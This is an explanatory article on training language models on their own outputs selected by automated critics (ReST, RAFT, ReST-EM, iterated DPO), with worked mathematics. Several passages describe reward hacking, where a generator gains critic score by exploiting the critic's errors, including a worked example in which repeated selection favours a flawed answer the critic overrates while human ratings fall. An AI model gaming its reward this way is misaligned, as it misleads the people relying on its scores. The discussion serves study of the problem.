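# Training language models on their own outputs chosen by an automated critic, and whether people prefer the results

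## Generators, critics and human ratings

Developers can improve a language model by training it on a selection of its own outputs. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, an automated critic scores them, and the developers train the model further on the answers that scored best. They may repeat this for several rounds, starting each one with the newly trained model. The main attraction is cost. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of the same judgment from a strong language model at less than a cent. But the critic is only a substitute for human readers. Although its scores usually rise from round to round, it is still disputed whether readers would agree that the outputs got better.

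### The generator

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and then to the token after that. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of these steps, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*:

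π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18, the product of the three. To produce text, a program draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Without this variety, a critic would have nothing to choose between. The generator is the model that writes the outputs and later trains on some of them.

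Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. For each example, the procedure computes a loss, −log π(y | x), and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it, which makes the example more probable. With natural logarithms, the loss for the output above is 1.71; if training raises the output's probability to 0.30, the loss falls to 1.20. Probabilities sum to one, so the total probability of all other outputs must fall by the same amount, although outputs that resemble the example tend to become more probable too, since the same parameters produce them all. The loss does not depend on why the example was chosen, so if a chosen answer is accurate and well organised but ends with a needless paragraph, fine-tuning makes that padding more probable along with the rest.

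### What critics learn from people

A critic is any automated system that scores outputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the common kinds as ways to encode human judgment once and reuse it on many outputs. The kinds differ in what people have to supply.

A reward model is trained on comparisons made by people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and pick the better one. They collected 64,832 such choices, took a language model that could already summarise, and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They then trained the model to give the higher number to the summary people had picked.

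The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between numbers and choices. It assumes that every output has a hidden strength, and that a person picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, this becomes

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives one summary 2.3 and another 1.3. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick the first summary 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these figures, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another output for the same prompt. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's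 choice. In the example, that loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first summary and 1.31 if the rater picked the second.

Giving each output a single strength is a strong simplification. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, one on which raters split eleven to eleven and one on which they were unanimous. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the split by giving both summaries the same score, but it would do so whether all 22 raters saw no difference or two groups of eleven had firm, opposite preferences.

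An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Human preferences reach it through the instructions people write and through whatever it absorbed in earlier training. Under a widely used prompt, which Lambert reprints, the judge must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then choose A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes warnings against being swayed by the answers' order or length, or by the assistants' names. Such warnings do not remove every fault. Lambert cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently and favoured their own answers over those of other models. This self-preference is a problem for a method in which the generator and judge may be the same model or closely related ones.

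A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to one prompt. The criteria usually have weights, and a judge marks each one as met or not met. In one example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles about clarity and avoiding redundancy. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an output meets the first and the last, it earns 7 out of 10 points. A person can write the rubric, but often a language model does, sometimes working from an expert's reference answer. In that case, people may contribute only the answer and some general instructions.

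In machine translation, critics are called metrics. Older metrics count the words or word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. Newer ones are neural networks trained on people's numerical ratings of machine translations; they predict the rating from the source sentence, the candidate translation and sometimes a human translation. Summarisation also has a word-overlap metric, ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices better than ROUGE did, and that people preferred summaries optimised for the reward model to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

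### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to use a critic is best-of-n sampling, in which the generator produces n outputs for a prompt, the critic scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. This leaves the generator's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of outputs towards higher scores than single draws would give. Fine-tuning the generator on the selected outputs moves it towards that new distribution.

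Researchers measure such a move with the KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a generator starts out producing two answers equally often, and training shifts it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Two identical distributions give zero. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice researchers draw outputs from the new generator and average log P(y) − log Q(y).

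A large divergence is a warning sign, though not proof of harm. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from the reward during training to discourage the generator from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen in its own training. The reward model's scores for outputs far from those are not supported by human judgments.

For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula. Replace each output by its percentile u, the share of the starting generator's outputs that score no higher. For single draws u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence is then the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected outputs, that is, log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average works out at −1/n, so the result is

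log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, about 1.8 nats. The growth is slow: n = 1,000 gives only 5.9.

Many papers used the formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper limit. The percentile argument assumes that every output is extremely unlikely, which isn't always true. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time. The true divergence is then 0.69 nats (it can never exceed log 2, whatever n is), but the formula gives 1.8. The formula is nearly exact when n draws will almost never contain the same text twice, which is usually the case for long answers.

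### How people rate outputs

Here, a human rating is a person's verdict on an output, collected independently of the critic. It is either a choice between two outputs or a number for one. With paired choices, the rater may also mark how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An even number of points removes the tie. With numerical scales, raters score each output separately. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. With pairs, raters don't have to decide what a 4 means, but their choices show only how the outputs compare, and an output can win every comparison because its rivals are weak. The overall scores in the Stiennon study measured quality directly. Summaries from the best model received a perfect 7 in 45% of cases, compared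 with 23% for the summaries that the Reddit posters themselves had written.

The raters may be crowdworkers hired online or professionals in the field, such as translators. Professionals cost more but are more likely to notice when a fluent sentence misrepresents its source. Training can narrow this gap. Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies. In an earlier project that used the same method, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Random choices would have produced 50% agreement.

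Even careful people who have discussed the task disagree on about a quarter of pairs, and small improvements take many judgments to detect. If two generators are equally good, the share of wins in 100 comparisons has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 55% to 45% result is weak evidence that one is better. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 comparisons.

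Raters should also not know which system wrote which output, and the outputs should be shuffled. Raters can still see surface features, especially length. The trained models of Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones. Controlling for length reduced the preference for these models by about 5%, though people still chose the best model's summaries over the human ones about 65% of the time.

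Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Collecting more judgments reduces noise but not bias, and a biased critic applies its bias to every output it scores.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

The proxy score is the one used in training. A gold score is a more trusted score that researchers keep out of training and use only as a check. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but researchers may want to check twenty stages of training, which would cost $50,000 for one run at 2,500 comparisons per stage and a dollar per comparison. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluation costs more as outputs get longer, and that on the hardest tasks people may need a model's help to spot the errors.

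Many studies therefore use a larger model in place of human raters. Typically, a large reward model labels pairs of outputs, and the researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels. The small model's scores guide training, while the large model's scores serve as the gold standard. This costs little and gives every output a gold score free of rater noise. But it assumes that the large model's scores track human opinion, which some readers will most want to see tested. If both models overrate long answers, both scores will rise as the answers lengthen. Lambert describes a variant from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who split one set of preference data in half and train a reward model on each half, one to guide training and the other to check it. This catches errors specific to one half but misses any that the raters' habits introduced into both.

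An independent check is necessary because choosing outputs by the critic's score almost guarantees that the score will rise. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner of a best-of-n draw beats a fresh single draw, by the critic's score, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With n = 16 and no ties, each of the seventeen texts is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw wins one time in seventeen and the selected output wins the other 94%. A critic that gave each text a fixed random number would produce the same 94%, and readers would notice no improvement. Fine-tuning on the winners then trains the generator to produce more of whatever the critic scores highly.

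Researchers have not settled whether people also prefer the outputs of later rounds, or for how many rounds that preference lasts. Some hold that a critic built on human judgments reflects those judgments, so selecting by its score gives people outputs they prefer. Others accept the early gains but argue that later rounds raise the critic's scores without improving human ratings. Still others attribute this problem to keeping the critic fixed while the generator changes, and hold that the gains can continue if developers update the critic between rounds.

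## How a model is trained on its own selected outputs, round by round

The three views differ on what happens after the first round or two, so it helps to follow a round closely. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) is a convenient example because it keeps sampling, scoring and fine-tuning separate. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) and tested it on machine translation. The exact recipe is no longer used, but methods in use in 2026 still combine most of the same steps.

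### The Grow step

ReST needs a generator that can already do the task, since the critic can only choose among the outputs the generator produces. Gulcehre and colleagues trained theirs in the usual way, by minimising the log loss on source sentences paired with human translations. One of their datasets, IWSLT 2014, has about 160,000 German sentences with English translations.

In the Grow step, the generator translates every source sentence many times. For IWSLT 2014, it produced 100 candidates per sentence, or 16 million translations in total. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0.8. At a temperature of 1, the generator follows its own probabilities exactly, and lower values make it favour its most probable tokens more strongly. The candidates still covered a broad range of scores, so the critic could select the higher-scoring ones.

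The critic then scores each candidate once, and the researchers store the score. For the critic, they used Metric X, a neural translation metric, in a version that takes only the source sentence and the candidate as input. A metric that also uses a human translation tends to reward candidates for resembling it, even where the human made a mistake, and has difficulty identifying candidates that are better than the human translation. But without a human translation, the critic is more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a generator gets high scores by exploiting the critic's errors.

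### The Improve step

The Improve step starts with a filter. With R(x, y) for the critic's score of translation y of sentence x, and τ for a threshold, the filter is

F(x, y; τ) = 1 if R(x, y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The generator then trains to reduce

J(θ) = average over the dataset of F(x, y; τ) × L(x, y; θ)

where θ stands for the generator's parameters and L is a loss, normally the log loss. A translation below the threshold has its loss multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on training. All translations above the threshold count equally, whether they cleared it narrowly or easily. With the log loss, then, minimising J(θ) is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted translations.

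Suppose the generator has written six translations of one sentence, and the critic has scored them 0.55, 0.68, 0.74, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.96.

| Threshold | Scores that pass | Translations left | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 6 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.74, 0.83, 0.91, 0.96 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.83, 0.91, 0.96 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91, 0.96 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |

Raising the threshold leaves fewer training examples, but the critic scores them higher on average. ReST raises it with each Improve step. Gulcehre and colleagues used thresholds of 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, skipping the low values in shorter runs. Each Improve step continues from the model the previous step produced. It uses a lower learning rate (smaller parameter changes at each update) because language models quickly overfit small datasets, memorising the examples and doing worse on new sentences.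 Within each step, the researchers trained for 500,000 updates and kept the saved version with the best critic score.

The first threshold in the algorithm must be higher than the dataset's average score. The accepted translations then have a higher average score than the dataset, so a generator that learned to reproduce them would score higher than before. In these experiments, the dataset average was never above 0.7.

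Using one threshold for all sentences can favour the easy ones. If every translation of a difficult sentence scores below 0.7, that sentence contributes nothing, while an easy one may contribute a hundred examples. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping a top percentage of each sentence's own candidates. The results were similar, and the gains levelled off beyond the 90th percentile.

There is also a short proof that imitating accepted outputs pushes up the share that pass the filter. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives it for rewards of 1 or 0, which is what a filter produces. Let π₀ be the generator that wrote the samples and π the one in training. The pass rate of π equals the average, over samples from π₀, of F × π/π₀. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u, so

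pass rate of π ≥ average of F × [1 + log(π/π₀)]

Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, the average of F × log π, which is J(θ) with its sign reversed. Lowering J(θ) therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound is exact when the two generators are identical and becomes looser as they diverge, which is one reason to draw fresh samples from time to time. If an accepted output has become twice as probable, the bound replaces the true factor of 2 with 1.69. If it has become ten times as probable, the bound replaces 10 with only 3.3.

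### Reusing samples and keeping human translations

Sampling takes the most computing time because a generator writes one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. ReST therefore reuses the samples from one Grow step in several Improve steps. Once the translations and their scores are stored, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 requires no new sampling or scoring. Developers can also read the filtered translations before training on them to check for problems with the critic.

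After three Improve steps, the generator could probably write translations that the critic would score higher than the samples it is still learning from. The next Grow step then begins. The latest generator translates the source sentences again, the critic scores the new candidates, and another sequence of thresholds follows.

The original human translations stay in the pool throughout. Gulcehre and colleagues kept them to stop the generator from drifting too far from human text, which could lead to model collapse, a degradation that can occur when models train on model-written data. But human translations must also pass the filter, which removes good ones that the critic underrates along with the bad ones. Human text also makes up only about 1% of the pool when each sentence has 100 samples and one human translation, unless developers give it extra weight.

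### The critic's scores

The supervised starting model for IWSLT 2014 had an average critic score of 70.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. After one Grow step and training on the whole unfiltered pool, the score was 71.9. Four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step followed by three Improve steps raised it to 83.1.

The small gain from unfiltered samples suggests that selection produced most of the improvement, although the four Improve steps also involved more training. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly by comparing two copies of the language model GLM-4.6, each fine-tuned on 1,181 records of the model's attempts at multi-step tasks. The copy trained on filtered records averaged 0.421 across several benchmarks. The copy trained on unfiltered records averaged 0.205, which was worse than the model's average before fine-tuning.

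A second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on Google's in-house set of English-to-Chinese translations.

Gulcehre and colleagues also compared ReST with online reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces a small batch, the critic scores it, the parameters change slightly, and the updated generator produces the next batch. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), at the time the usual algorithm for training on human preferences. PPO reached a critic score of 71.6, about level with unfiltered ReST, but its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. BLEU, an older metric, counts word sequences shared with a human translation and penalises translations that are too short. A drop of 8 is large on its usual scale of 0 to 100.

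A slightly higher critic score with much lower overlap is a plausible sign of reward hacking. But this was a single PPO set-up, and BLEU is a crude measure that can penalise a good translation for using different words. A steady BLEU score also doesn't show that readers liked the ReST translations better. When people rated them, they ranked the ReST variants differently from the critic.

Gulcehre and colleagues tried several more elaborate training losses from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, but the simple log loss gave the highest critic scores. The trained generators still benefited from best-of-n sampling. With fewer than ten candidates, the best ReST model matched the critic score that the supervised model needed 200 candidates to reach.

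### RAFT: keeping the best answer to each prompt

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) published a similar method, *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a few months earlier. Each round applies best-of-n sampling to every prompt, with n written as K, and fine-tunes the generator on the winning samples. In ReST's terms, RAFT has one Improve step per Grow step and accepts a fixed fraction of the samples, 1/K, instead of using a rising threshold.

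Ranking answers to the same prompt suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores mean little when compared across prompts. It also ensures that every prompt contributes a training example, even when all K answers are poor.

Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. Each round used 2,048 prompts. With K = 32 samples per prompt, the reward model's average score rose from 0.772 to 2.294 over roughly ten to twelve rounds. A PPO run reached 2.077, and another with a weaker penalty on KL divergence reached about 2.16. Increasing K brought diminishing returns. In a separate comparison at a lower temperature, K = 8 gave 2.180 and K = 32 gave 2.329. Because quadrupling the samples raised the score so little, they preferred to run more rounds.

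They also asked seven people to compare answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. RAFT beat the first PPO run 66 to 14, with 20 ties. It beat the run with the weaker penalty 44 to 32, with 24 ties, a margin that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons were between methods, so they don't show whether people preferred RAFT's later rounds to its earlier ones.

### ReST-EM: keeping only correct answers

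For mathematics and programming, the critic can be a simpler program that compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, adapted ReST to use this kind of critic. They called their version ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that also alternates between two steps.

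When scores are only 0 or 1, every threshold between them accepts the same outputs, so raising the threshold changes nothing and each round needs only one Improve step. Singh and colleagues also left human-written solutions out of the training data. They generated 32 attempts per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten correct solutions for each so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

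ReST-EM also changes which model is fine-tuned in each round. In ReST and RAFT, fine-tuning continues from the latest generator. In ReST-EM, the latest generator produces the samples, but a fresh copy of the original base model is trained on them. Earlier rounds therefore affect the next one only through the samples, and small parameter changes do not accumulate across rounds. Singh and colleagues tested both approaches with a version of Google's PaLM 2. Both did about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but restarting from the base model gave clearly better results on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

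More rounds helped in mathematics. The larger PaLM 2 model solved 41.9% of the test problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples per problem, so sampling from an improved model helped more than taking extra samples from the original. In programming, however, a second round reduced test performance while results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems compared with 7,500 in mathematics. Extra rounds could therefore do harm even when the critic was a set of tests and not a model of human taste.

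### Learning from rejected outputs

ReST, RAFT and ReST-EM discard the outputs that fail. Iterated preference optimization trains on them as well. In each round the current generator writes several outputs per prompt, the critic's scores determine which are better, and training uses pairs made up of a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The usual loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO):

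−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the generator in training, π₀ is a fixed earlier copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β × log(π/π₀) in place of the reward model's score. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred output's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.63.

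The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it would also fall to 0.63 if the preferred output halved in probability and the rejected one dropped to an eighth. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that correct solutions became less probable during training with plain DPO. They added the ordinary log loss on the preferred output, which pushes its probability back up.

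One experiment used Llama-2-70B-Chat and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to train it further. Accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after successive rounds, with the fourth adding only half a point. A single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds.

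Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone gave 65.2% after one round, compared with 73.1% for the method with pairs. Pang and colleagues found that training on correct solutions raised the probability of similar but incorrect ones by almost as much, which probably explains the gap. Including the rejected solutions teaches the model how correct and incorrect solutions differ.

Training on rejected outputs is also risky, because an objective that simply lowers their log-probabilities can keep changing the model indefinitely. A log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of ReST and ReST-EM to leaving out rejected outputs.

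Later results on the value of rejected outputs are mixed. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics by several methods and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. RAFT reached 52.3% and iterated DPO 48.8%. Their formula for DPO lacks the extra log-loss term, which may partly explain its lower score. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that became standard for reasoning models after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt, makes those that score above the group's average more probable, and makes the others less probable. It reached 56.3%, but RAFT reached 56.1% without using rejected answers once it had two corrections. One adjusts for samples from a slightly outdated generator, and the other limits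 the size of updates.

RAFT and GRPO differed more in how they improved during training than in their final scores. RAFT improved faster over the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its outputs quickly became less varied. With fewer different solutions to select from, its improvement slowed and GRPO overtook it.

### Forms in use in 2026

Repeated fine-tuning on accepted outputs is now often one stage in a longer process. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes four stages in the training of DeepSeek-R1: fine-tuning on selected examples of reasoning, online reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then more reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a model that handles images and text. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four attempts per question, and filtering left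 about a million examples. The developers then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples, much as in ReST-EM.

Developers usually call this stage rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard way to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The paper introduces a variant that keeps failed attempts. An LLM judge checks every step, and the model trains on the sound steps while still seeing the faulty ones as context. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the standard method, which discards failed attempts, raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%, and the variant raised it by 3.7%.

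The filters are often more detailed than a threshold. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather reporting, kept only answers that were fully correct, used the required tool and followed the output format. It kept at most two answers per question, preferring those with fewer errors when running code, then fewer turns, then shorter text. Such tie-breakers are also part of the critic, because they train the generator to be brief as well as correct.

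Some projects apply the same kind of filter to another model's outputs. *Marathoner* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on 40,820 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K3. This is distillation, so it avoids the concern with ReST's later rounds that a model's own habits feed back into its training data.

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) builds directly on ReST, using its sampling and filtering steps to decide where online training should begin. The generator first writes several programs per problem, and a test suite scores them. The method drops problems on which all attempts score about the same, because GRPO learns from differences within a group. For each remaining problem, it takes some opening lines from the best program and has the generator write new completions for them during GRPO training. The generator never trains to copy the best program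 itself. After two rounds, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.5% on six programming benchmarks, up from 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO reached 59.0%, and a variant of ReST-EM that uses DPO reached 52.6%. The three other models in the main comparison gained less over their starting scores, between 3.6 and 6.7 points.

The distinction between training in rounds and training online has also become less sharp. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the samples receives the latest parameters. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 47.4% of the problems in a mathematics test. DPO using only samples from the starting model raised this to 53.7%. Giving the sampling model the latest parameters every 100 updates raised it to 58.9%, about the same as doing so after every update.

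Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ordinary user requests, whose answers no program can check. A reward model chose the best and worst of each set of answers, and an LLM judge compared each model with a fixed competitor. The starting model won 27.3% of the comparisons. Training on its original samples raised the win rate to 53.2%, and refreshing the samples every ten updates raised it to 81.6%. The reward model and the judge were both language models, so these much larger gains have not been checked against human ratings.

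## What repeated sampling and filtering do to the critic's preferences

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses fairly simple algebra to show where repeated rounds would lead if a generator learned to imitate the critic's selections perfectly. The paper's motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers users four pictures per prompt. The pictures that users pick end up in public datasets, and so in the training data of later models. The selector in this theory is a person, but the mathematics requires only a score, which could equally come from a reward model or an LLM judge.

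### One round of selection

The generator draws K outputs and the selector picks one. A higher score makes an output more likely to win, without making it certain:

P(xₖ wins) = e^(r(xₖ)) / [e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))]

With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next generator trains only on the winners. If it reproduces their distribution exactly, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × H(x)

where pₜ(x) is the probability of output x after t rounds, and H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 other samples. Outputs with H above 1 become more common, and the rest become rarer. H can't exceed K, because an output can't win more than every time. As K grows, H approaches a simple limit:

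H(x) = e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r over the generator's current outputs)

Comparing more samples at a time makes each round of selection stronger. Suppose a generator has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the critic scores them 0, 1 and 2. With K = 2 samples compared at a time, one round multiplies C's probability by 1.57, raising it from 0.10 to 0.16. With a very large K, one round multiplies it by 3.18, raising it to 0.32.

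### Many rounds

Repeating the large-K step multiplies the factors, so the scores add up in the exponent. After t rounds, pₜ(x) is proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x))

The same expression appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible generator for that objective has probabilities proportional to p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β), so t rounds of selection produce the same distribution as optimal RLHF with β = 1/t. Developers using RLHF set β directly, but those who run more rounds of selection may weaken the penalty without meaning to, since β falls from 1 after one round to 0.1 after ten.

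The improvement in each round depends on how much the scores vary. In the large-K case, the average of e^r rises by its variance divided by its current value. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

[(K − 1)/K] × (variance of e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest score the generator can reach. In the example, the average of e^r starts at 2.33 and rises by 1.51, 1.65, 1.07 and 0.50 over the first four rounds, towards a maximum of 7.39. The second gain is larger than the first because the variance grows while C is becoming common, and only then shrinks.

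Ferbach and colleagues show that the variance in the critic's scores eventually vanishes, as the generator converges on the highest-scoring outputs it could already produce, in their original proportions. If two answers tie for the top score and one was three times as likely at the start, it stays three times as likely. A critic score that levels off after several rounds may therefore mean only that the critic gives all the generator's remaining outputs the same score.

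### When people and the critic disagree

Now give the three answers human values as well, on a scale from 0 to 1. A is useless and gets 0. B is good and gets 1. C looks impressive but contains a serious mistake, and gets 0.3. The critic misses the mistake. With a large K, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | Critic's mean | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
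| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.82 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 |

The first round mostly removes A, which people and the critic both dislike, so both mean scores rise. Little of A is left after that, so selection mainly replaces B with C, which the critic prefers but people do not. The human mean falls below its starting point by round 3, while the critic's mean rises throughout.

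Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider what happens when malicious users make some of the selections, following a different score from that of honest users. Honest selections raise the average of the honest users' score in proportion to that score's variance. Malicious selections add a term that depends on the covariance between the two scores. If outputs that rate highly on one score tend to rate poorly on the other, the covariance is negative and the average may fall.

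When an automated critic makes all the selections, only the covariance matters. For large K, the human mean changes in each round by exactly

Cov(v, e^r) / (average of e^r)

where v is the human value of an output and the covariance is over the generator's current outputs. In the example it is +0.31 at the start, −0.18 after one round and −0.57 after two. The critic and the people have not changed their minds about any answer. Only the mix of answers has changed. A critic can therefore agree well with people on the starting generator's outputs and still mislead training two rounds later.

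The kind of error also matters. Wei and Zhang simulated users who preferred some classes of image to others, and reversed the preference labels on 20% of image pairs. When they chose the pairs to do as much damage as possible, the users' average reward fell steadily over the rounds. When they chose the pairs at random, it rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, and results varied a lot between runs. An automated critic's errors aren't chosen to do damage, but a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, is more like the targeted errors than the random ones.

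The word "provably" in the title of Ferbach and colleagues' paper applies to the preferences of whoever selects the outputs, whether people or a critic. When a critic selects them, the proof covers the critic's score, and human ratings rise with that score only as long as the covariance between the two stays positive.

### What the theory assumes

The proofs assume that each new generator fits the selected outputs exactly. They also assume that scores have an upper limit, that the starting generator gives some probability to outputs at or near that limit, and that samples are unlimited. The scoring rule stays the same in every round.

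Unlimited sampling is the least realistic of these. Suppose an output has a starting probability of one in a trillion and scores 5 points above everything else. In theory, its odds grow by a factor of 148 per round, and it dominates after six rounds. In practice, a developer who draws 100 samples per prompt will almost certainly never see it. Finite sampling therefore gives some protection against rare outputs that exploit the critic, but it also misses rare outputs that are good. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time, and the generator can't learn from it when it is missing.

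Because the generator does not fit the selected answers exactly, training on them also makes similar answers more likely, including some it would hardly ever have produced before. The generator can therefore move gradually beyond its starting outputs, towards better answers or towards answers that the critic wrongly rates highly.

Selection in practice is also often stricter than in the theory. RAFT always keeps the top-scoring sample, whereas in the theory that sample is only more likely to be chosen. If the generator fits the selected outputs exactly, a second round of best-of-16 is the same as best-of-256, because each of the 16 new outputs is already the best of 16. A third round is the same as best-of-4,096. By the formula given earlier for best-of-n, the KL divergence rises from 1.8 nats after the first round to 4.5 after the second and 7.3 after the third. With a fixed threshold, filtering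 again changes nothing once an exactly fitted generator produces only outputs above it, so further progress requires a rising threshold such as ReST's.

Despite these simplifications, small experiments with real image generators show the predicted pattern. Ferbach and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and used a score to select 2,500. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and repeated selection amplified this unintended preference, making the class proportions increasingly unequal.

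### What reference data change

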